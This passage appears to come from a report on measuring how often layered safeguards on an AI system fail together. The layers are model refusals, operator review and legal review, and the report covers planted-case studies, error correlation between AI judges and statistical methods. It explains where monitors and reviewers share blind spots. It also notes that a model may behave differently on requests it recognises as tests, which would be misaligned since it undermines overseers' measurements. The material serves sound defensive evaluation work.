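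| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | Yes, it is the system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | Yes, the provider controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | At most a cloud provider | Later changes would show, because outsiders witness signed records |
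| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, with fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Secure hardware also guards against records that were false from the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weak point is enough for an attack or a fault to get through. An auditor who runs the audited model and relies on the model's account of its own work gets 0, even if appointed by a regulator. If a developer won't disclose what its system runs on, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1.

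Under this scheme, a person who repeats an important check without AI shares none of the system's technology. The hospital's lawyer would lose that advantage by using the same model for the check. Hiring an outside law firm would raise the grade for control to 2, but the overall grade could still be 0 if the firm's research tool ran on the hospital's model.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many faults different audits would find in an AI system that checks a company's purchases, to show how much the grades might matter. In their example of an ordinary internal audit, a team uses a second AI system from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. This audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults for which those logs contain evidence.

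That figure is calculated from assumed inputs, not measured. It assumes that each AI system misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a common cause, and that the internal team reports 60% of what the second system finds. With those inputs, the common-shock formula implies that the second system catches only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors would find themselves.

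The same calculation suggests that changing the technology can help more than changing the auditor. An outside firm that used the same model family would find and report 8.9% of the hardest-to-detect faults, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different technology and the most secure records would find and report 51.6%. The 51.6% figure assumes that models from several developers, combined with fixed checks, share very few errors. Under a less optimistic assumption, the figure falls to 30.6%, still more than three times the outside firm's result.

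Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a beta factor of 0.46, derived from Kohli's nine judges, for a model from a different developer without those extra safeguards. This factor is about nine times the upper figure given earlier for diverse electronics, but it is a rough guess for audits because Kohli's models were comparing sentences.

### Using a different developer's model

The hospital's lawyer could switch to a research tool that runs on another developer's model. This would remove some shared causes of failure, such as a fault in one company's filter, but the best models still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent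 judges. Across the study's six leading models, errors were about as correlated between developers as among three of Google's models.

The errors of small open-weight models were much more distinctive, with a correlation of only 0.07 to those of the leading models, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote strong ones. A mixed panel of eleven models was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%, though that difference is small for so few pairs.

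Layers of protection usually differ from a vote because any one of them can stop a case, so a weak model can't cancel a strong model's correct objection. For example, suppose the first model misses 8% of harmful cases, and two possible second models have the error rates and correlations from Hossain and colleagues.

| Second model | Misses when alone | Correlation with the first | Both miss | Share of the first model's misses it catches |
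|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 40% |
| A small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 55% |

The weaker model catches more of the first model's misses because it fails on different cases. But if its error rate were the same on harmless cases, it would also object to about a third of them, compared with 8% for the leading model. An organisation could accept that many false alarms for a few serious decisions, but probably not for routine work.

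Using a different model for review also doesn't help when both models lack the relevant specialist knowledge. Zietsman (2026) gave each of five short programs one error that broke a specialist rule, and had four AI reviewers from three model families check every program five times. All four missed a breach of a medical coding rule every time. Another program used the wrong fuel reserves for aircraft, and Google's reviewer caught this in all five attempts while the other three never did. Switching to Google's reviewer would therefore have caught the fuel error but not the medical coding error.

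Automated tests based on the written rules caught all five errors. This comparison favours the tests, because whoever wrote them knew where the errors were. But in an earlier trial, comments in the programs had accidentally stated the correct rules, so the AI reviewer could check the code against them without having to recall them. Zietsman removed the comments for that reason.

The hospital could apply the same idea by requiring a written checklist before it shares any records. The checklist would cover, among other things, whether the records mention addiction treatment and whether each patient has consented. Software could search for the relevant treatment codes and consent forms without relying on a language model's judgement. Somebody who knows the law would have to write the checklist, and should work from the statutes before asking a model what to include.

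## How the dependence could be estimated

An organisation can measure how often its own layers miss the same cases instead of relying on correlations from studies of other models and reviewers. It needs the model's miss rate on harmful cases, the staff's miss rate on the cases the model missed, and the lawyers' miss rate on the cases both missed. Multiplying the three gives the joint miss rate. If the model misses 10% of harmful cases, the staff miss 40% of those, and the lawyers miss 75% of what remains, then 3% get through (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.75).

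This calculation is correct however strongly the layers depend on one another. Independence matters only if the calculation uses staff's and lawyers' miss rates on harmful cases in general. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) multiplies stand-alone miss rates of this kind for layers of cyber defence, and states its assumption that the layers detect attacks independently.

Stand-alone rates are easier to get because each team can measure its own without the others, but they can mislead even about whether an improvement helps. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested safeguards for AI agents and found that extra rules for cloud services cut a filter's own misses by a fifth but stopped none of the harmful actions that had got past any panel of three AI judges.

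### Why operating records mislead

Staff see only what the model let through, and lawyers see only what staff approved, so any problem they catch is one the earlier checks missed. But an organisation can't calculate how often each check fails on such problems from ordinary work alone, because it can't count misses it never discovers.

Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 900. Staff stop 60 of the other 100, lawyers stop 10 of the remaining 40, and 30 go ahead. Complaints or investigations later reveal only six of those 30. The records then show 16 misses by staff, the 10 that the lawyers caught and the six that were revealed later.

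| | True miss rate | Miss rate in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, on cases the model missed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 16 of 76 (21%) |
| Lawyers, on cases the model and staff missed | 30 of 40 (75%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

About 8% of the recorded cases that got past the model also got past both operator and legal review. The true figure is 30%. Because harm is underreported, Srivastava (2026) treats observed harm as a lower bound on true harm in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems, and notes that any correction for underreporting is itself an assumption.

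The records also lack a comparison group. Lawyers who miss 75% of the cases that reach them may be poor at spotting any problem, or they may be good lawyers who see only the hardest cases. Better training might help the first group, and a separate source of facts might help the second. To tell them apart, the organisation needs to know how the lawyers do on cases the model caught, but lawyers rarely see those because a refusal normally ends the request.

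### Sending refused cases to staff and lawyers

An organisation can fill this gap by taking a random sample of refused requests and sending them to staff and lawyers as if the model had complied. Someone has to write the missing answer or generate it with an unfiltered copy of the model on an isolated system. A coordinator keeps a list of these cases and, if the reviewers approve one, stops it before anyone acts on it.

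The sample of refusals has to be random, because users mostly complain about refusals of harmless requests, and safety teams remember refusals of unusually blatant harmful ones. Experts must also decide which of the sampled requests were harmful. If they judge 120 of 200 to be harmful and the lawyers approve 18 of those, the lawyers' miss rate on cases the model caught is 15%.

Finding harmful requests that the model answered is much harder. If one answered request in 500 is harmful, experts would have to read about 20,000 answered requests to find 40 harmful ones. Planting cases avoids this search because the organisation already knows which ones are harmful.

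### Designing a planted-case study

A panel should decide the right answers before any layer sees the cases. It needs people who know the facts and people who know the law, and none of them should have written the rules or legal opinions that the layers apply. Otherwise the panel may repeat a mistaken legal opinion, and the study will count the lawyers' mistake as correct. The panel shouldn't consult the model under test either.

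Panel members should judge each case separately and then compare answers. For one set of cases in *Evaluate the Stack*, an outside annotator relabelled 224 proposed actions without seeing the original labels and agreed with 193 of them. The researchers discarded the other 31. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some hard cases, where joint misses are most likely. An organisation could keep the disputed cases as a separate group and report results with and without them.

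The cases should match the organisation's real mix of work, or the results should be reweighted to match. The study also needs harmless cases, because without them a lawyer who rejected everything would appear to make no errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which proposes a similar test for AI systems that write and check software, recommends reporting each kind of fault separately. Analysts and lawyers might fail independently on mistaken identities but together on obscure legal restrictions, and an average would hide the difference.

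The organisation should first test each layer alone on every case. Operator staff get the request and the underlying material without the model's answer, and lawyers get the file without anyone's verdict. This shows how much the layers' misses overlap when none can defer to another. A second test runs comparable cases through the normal sequence, with each layer given its usual information. Staff and lawyers would remember cases they had already judged, so the second test needs new cases or different people.

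Small mistakes in running the test can spoil the results. *Evaluate the Stack* reports that an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log. The paper also found that written descriptions of the cases could give away the answer. On one set, a DeepSeek model's misses fell from seven to zero when it could read the descriptions.

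Researchers must also decide how to score a reviewer who passes a doubtful case to someone else. GPT-5.5 did this with 47 of 560 harmful actions in the same study. Its miss rate was 1.4% with those cases counted as catches and 9.8% with them counted as misses, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. An analyst who marks a file "for legal attention" has helped only if the lawyer then deals with the problem. The test of the normal sequence can show whether the lawyer does.

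### A worked example with 400 cases

Suppose the organisation tests the layers alone on 400 harmful planted cases. The model misses 40, the lawyers miss 80, and both miss 20.

| | Lawyers miss | Lawyers catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Model catches | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

If the misses were independent, the lawyers would miss 20% of the model's 40 misses, or eight cases. They actually miss 20 of them, so their conditional miss rate is 50%. On the cases the model caught, they miss only 17%. The correlation is:

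(0.05 − 0.10 × 0.20) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25

With a correlation of 0.25, the lawyers stop only half of the cases that get past the model, rather than the 80% expected from their overall record.

The 50% comes from only 40 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 65% by the standard Wilson method. For the cases the model caught, the interval is 13% to 21%. The two intervals are far apart, so the dependence is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is still uncertain. The calculation also assumes that the judgements are independent of one another. If one lawyer read all 400 files, the result would describe that lawyer better than the legal department, so the study should use several lawyers.

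The organisation then runs another 400 cases through the normal sequence. Suppose the model misses 40 again, staff approve 16 of those, and lawyers approve 12 of the 16. The joint miss rate is 3%, with an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. The lawyers' miss rate on the cases that reached them is 75%, but with only 16 cases the interval is 51% to 90%.

The organisation could narrow these intervals by running 2,000 harmful cases through the model, which costs little compared with a lawyer's time, and could expect about 200 misses. The lawyers would read those 200 and a random 200 of the cases the model caught. They would still read 400 files, but the interval around a 50% conditional miss rate would shrink to between 43% and 57%. The cases the model missed would make up half of these files but a tenth of all the harmful cases, so the lawyers' overall miss rate has to be a weighted average: 0.1 × 50%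 + 0.9 × 17%, or about 20%. The main expense would be writing 2,000 realistic cases.

### A similar audit for hospitals

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose a paired-error audit for hospitals that want to use a language model as a second check on diagnoses. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a standard chosen in advance. It then counts how often both were right, only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong. Finally, the hospital repeats the audit with clinicians using the model, because how far they will defer to it can't be measured from separate answers.

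In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. The 1.5% rate in the example is 2.1 times that, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.10.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, with a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. This test is very demanding, because at the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

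For most organisations, a limit on the joint miss rate itself would be more practical. If an audit of 1,000 cases found seven shared errors, about as many as independence would predict in the hospital example, the upper end of the interval would be about 1.4%. That would meet a 2% limit, even though the audit couldn't show that the errors were independent.

### Changing one link at a time

A table of joint misses doesn't show what caused them, and later analysis may not either. *Evaluate the Stack* estimated how much of the overlap between AI judges came from cases that were hard for every layer. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers the researchers used to measure difficulty and how they counted cases passed to a human.

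An experiment can give a better estimate by removing one link between the layers and leaving the rest of the process unchanged. The organisation could take cases that the model and staff both missed and assign them at random to groups of lawyers who work under different conditions. The miss rates in this table are invented.

| What the lawyers see | Link removed | Lawyers miss |
|---|---|---|
| The usual file, answer and approval | None | 75% |
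| No answer from the model | Deference to the model | 70% |
| No approval from staff | Reliance on earlier review | 65% |
| Facts from a separate source | Shared data | 35% |
| Separate facts, no answer, no approval | All three | 25% |

With these results, the organisation should spend its money on a separate source of facts, though hiding the staff's approval would also help a little. The reductions from removing each link separately may not add up to the reduction from removing all three, because a lawyer who finds a contradiction in the facts may also stop trusting the approval. Even with all three links removed, the lawyers miss slightly more than their overall 20%, perhaps because these cases are hard or because the lawyers and the model's rules rely on the same mistaken reading of the law.

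Large effects take fewer cases to detect than small ones. About two dozen cases in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 75% miss rate from 35%, but distinguishing 75% from 65% would take about 330 in each group. A small study could therefore find the main cause and overlook the lesser ones.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind in medicine, a randomised trial of different ways for clinicians and an AI model to work together on diagnoses. In a later analysis of 58 sampled cases from that trial, Amoei and colleagues found that the model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. The model can therefore copy the person, just as the person can copy the model, so letting staff state their own view in a request may make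 the model less useful as a check.

Researchers can also pass a known error through one link. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when they received incorrect recommendations from a language model, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

### How many cases rare failures need

A study of good layers may find no joint misses at all, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence. Srivastava lists the number of clean cases needed:

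| To show that the rate is below | Cases needed with no joint miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding no joint misses in 300 cases supports only an upper limit of about 1% on the joint miss rate. An organisation that faces 10,000 harmful requests a year could get this result and still let through 100 of them.

Testing 3,000 harmful cases takes limited staff time, because people read only the cases the model fails to refuse. If the model fails to refuse 10%, staff read 300 harmful cases, plus enough harmless ones to keep the test realistic. If staff approve 30 of the 300, the lawyers read those 30. The 3,000 cases have to be distinct, because rewording 100 cases 30 times each mostly repeats the same 100 tests.

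Testing each layer on a few hundred cases and multiplying the three upper limits assumes independence again. Each limit also applies only to the kinds of case in the study. If the planted cases contain no forged documents, finding no failures provides no evidence about forgeries.

### Making planted cases look real

Accredited forensic laboratories must test their analysts, who usually know which samples are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that the test samples arrive with different packaging and paperwork from real evidence. It also cites research suggesting that the samples are often too easy and that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. If cases planted to test model refusals, operator review and legal review had the same faults, these layers would look better than they are.

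*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center made its tests harder to recognise. The centre studied how evidence normally reached each department, then submitted test samples the same way, in fields including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. This tests the laboratory's whole process as well as the individual analyst.

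An organisation using AI could send planted cases through its ordinary request system, with a plausible requester and the usual deadline. Afterwards it could ask reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If they guess better than chance, the measured miss rates are probably too low. The model may also react to signs that a request is artificial, so the organisation should compare the model's behaviour on planted and real requests of the same kind.

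Reviewers may become more alert if the study makes harmful cases more common than usual. Planting one harmful case in every 100 reduces that effect, but a study with 400 planted cases would then require about 40,000 ordinary ones. The organisation could run the study over a year, or accept a higher planting rate and treat the result as optimistic. For military strikes, planted targets should be used in exercises, where no mistake by the coordinator can lead to an attack.

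Weapons reviews are too infrequent for this approach. A government could give the same mock weapon file to several qualified reviewers, perhaps from different countries, and compare their answers with an expert panel's. The reviewers would know it was an exercise, and the result would reveal little about how they would respond to pressure from a minister who wanted the weapon.

Borrowed test cases can also give the wrong estimate of dependence. On the main cases in *Evaluate the Stack*, an AI judge and a filter with 174 fixed rules seemed to fail almost independently. On 558 risky commands that another team had collected, every layer missed most of them, and the failures of the same kind of pair were about midway between independent and completely dependent. An organisation should therefore estimate dependence from cases like its own. It should also keep those cases secret and replace them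 regularly, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises, because anyone who learns them can tune a system to pass.

### Measuring operator review with R-BED

Many organisations could begin with operator review, the middle layer. Srivastava proposes measuring it by planting errors at a realistic workload and recording several things:

- how many of the errors reviewers detect
- how often they approve a recommendation that the tester knows is wrong
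- how often they reject a correct one
- how long they spend on each case
- whether they raise the alarm before harm would occur.

The organisation sets the pass marks in advance and compares them with the pessimistic end of each interval. Very quick reviews that almost always end in approval suggest rubber-stamping. If reviewers can't block or reverse the action, the safeguard fails regardless of their scores. For the most serious harms, results from a team's evaluation of itself don't count.

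These measures give the conditional miss rate only if the planted errors resemble the model's own. A tester might plant a wrong date, which is easy to spot, when the model's typical error is a persuasive but mistaken argument. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by the miss rate on errors from other sources. If the failures were independent, this ratio would be 1. If reviewers miss 40% of the model's errors and 20% of the others, the ratio is 2, which points to dependence.

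Srivastava also treats two safeguards as possibly correlated until someone has tested them while both are weakened. For the three layers, testers could run planted cases on a day when the filter is partly out of service and the staff have a backlog. Separate tests of a broken filter and an overworked team wouldn't show what happens when one emergency causes both.

R-BED is a specification, and its worked example uses invented data. Nobody has tested whether organisations that adopt it make better decisions.

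### Checklists, expert judgement and incident records

Organisations that can't run a planted-case study sometimes use engineering checklists. The standard IEC 61508 estimates the beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause, from 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity and training. Each answer has a score, and the total score determines the factor. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, point out that the standard gives no basis for the scores, which makes it hard to add questions.

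They propose 33 more questions, many about human factors, and a different scoring method that starts from a ceiling of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on whether the organisation's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor. These ceilings are also based on judgement. In the 400-case example, a shared cause would need to account for 40% of the model's misses (16 of 40) to produce the observed overlap under the common-shock model, so even the highest ceiling would be too low.

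The questions themselves are more useful than the scores. Several translate easily to AI safeguards.

| Question about safety equipment | Equivalent for the three layers |
|---|---|
| Do the sensors work on different physical principles? | Does any layer check the facts in a different way? |
| Do different people maintain each channel? | Do different people write the model's rules and the lawyers' guidance? |
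| Can the channels exchange information beyond what testing and voting require? | Do reviewers see earlier verdicts before they decide? |

A worrying answer identifies a coupling factor worth testing, but it doesn't show how often the layers will fail together. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes the annex containing this method as covering hardware-related effects, so there is no reason to expect the method's numbers to apply to analysts and lawyers.

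Expert judgement has a similar weakness, as with the undocumented values in THERP, the method for human error described earlier. If an organisation has to rely on it, experts will probably find it easier to estimate a conditional miss rate than a correlation. They could estimate how many harmful cases the lawyers would miss out of 100 that the model missed. The individual miss rates limit this estimate. If lawyers miss 5% of all harmful cases and the model misses 20%, the lawyers can miss at most a quarter of the cases the model misses.

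Incident records are a better basis when there are enough of them. The NRC can draw on analyses of more than 900 events since 1969 that might have led to a reactor accident. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its beta factors and checklists for petroleum equipment on operational experience. AI deployments have no comparable public record.

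Even in nuclear power, a single ratio from past incidents can hide differences between causes. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* proposes estimating two numbers for each cause: the share of failures it accounts for, and how often those failures spread. In the paper's illustrative data, maintenance causes 35% of pump failures, and 3% of those spread. The environment causes 50%, and 5.7% of those spread. For two pumps that share a maintenance team and a room, 3.9% of failures are therefore common-cause (0.35 × 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.057). For two pumps that share only an installation procedure, the figure is 0.1%.

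The same approach would work for AI safeguards if investigators recorded why each layer missed a case. An agency might learn that false facts nearly always spread from staff to lawyers but that data-entry errors rarely do. The agency would still need a way to find unreported misses.

### Capture-recapture

Epidemiologists use a statistical method called capture-recapture to estimate how many people with a disease appear in neither of two registers. If one register lists A people, the other lists B, and C people appear in both, the estimated total number of people with the disease is A × B / C.

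The method depends on the assumption that this whole exercise is meant to test. In the 400-case example, the model catches 360 cases, the lawyers catch 320, and both catch 300. Someone who didn't know the true total would estimate it as:

360 × 320 / 300 = 384

The two layers found 380 different cases between them, so the method estimates that both missed only four, when they actually missed 20. The layers tend to catch the same easy cases, so their findings overlap more than those of independent layers would, and this extra overlap lowers the method's estimate of how many cases remain.

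Medical registers can also depend on each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, gives the example of a doctor who reports a death as work-related after the authorities have already learned of it. Two registers alone can't reveal such a link. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because testing for dependence among some sources requires an additional one.

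If an organisation has three layers and each judges every case separately, it could treat them as three sources for capture-recapture and estimate how pairs of layers depend on each other. It would still have to assume something about how all three interact, because it can't observe the cases that all three missed. Capture-recapture may show that an organisation has missed at least some cases, but if dependence is positive, the method's estimate of missed cases is too low to use as a safety limit.

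### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have put the same cases through a model, the staff who supervise it and an institution's lawyers. The closest research examines pairs of layers. Shi and colleagues, for example, compared people's answers with and without a model's help. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own clinicians and model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a joint test of AI systems that build, defend and attack software, but no one has run it.

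*Evaluate the Stack* comes closest to the planted-case method, although it includes no people. One AI judge missed 59 of 560 harmful actions. A second AI judge missed 29 of those 59 (49%), compared with 10.5% of all 560. The rule-based filter missed seven of the 59 (12%), close to its overall miss rate of 13.4%.

The researchers could not establish that the filter fails independently of the AI judges, although its result looks like independence. Before collecting most of the judges' answers again, they had set a standard that the filter's odds of missing an action should differ by less than a factor of two between actions the judge missed and actions it caught. None of the four filter-judge pairs met that standard. For three of the pairs, 560 harmful actions were too few to meet it even if the filter and judge had been perfectly independent.
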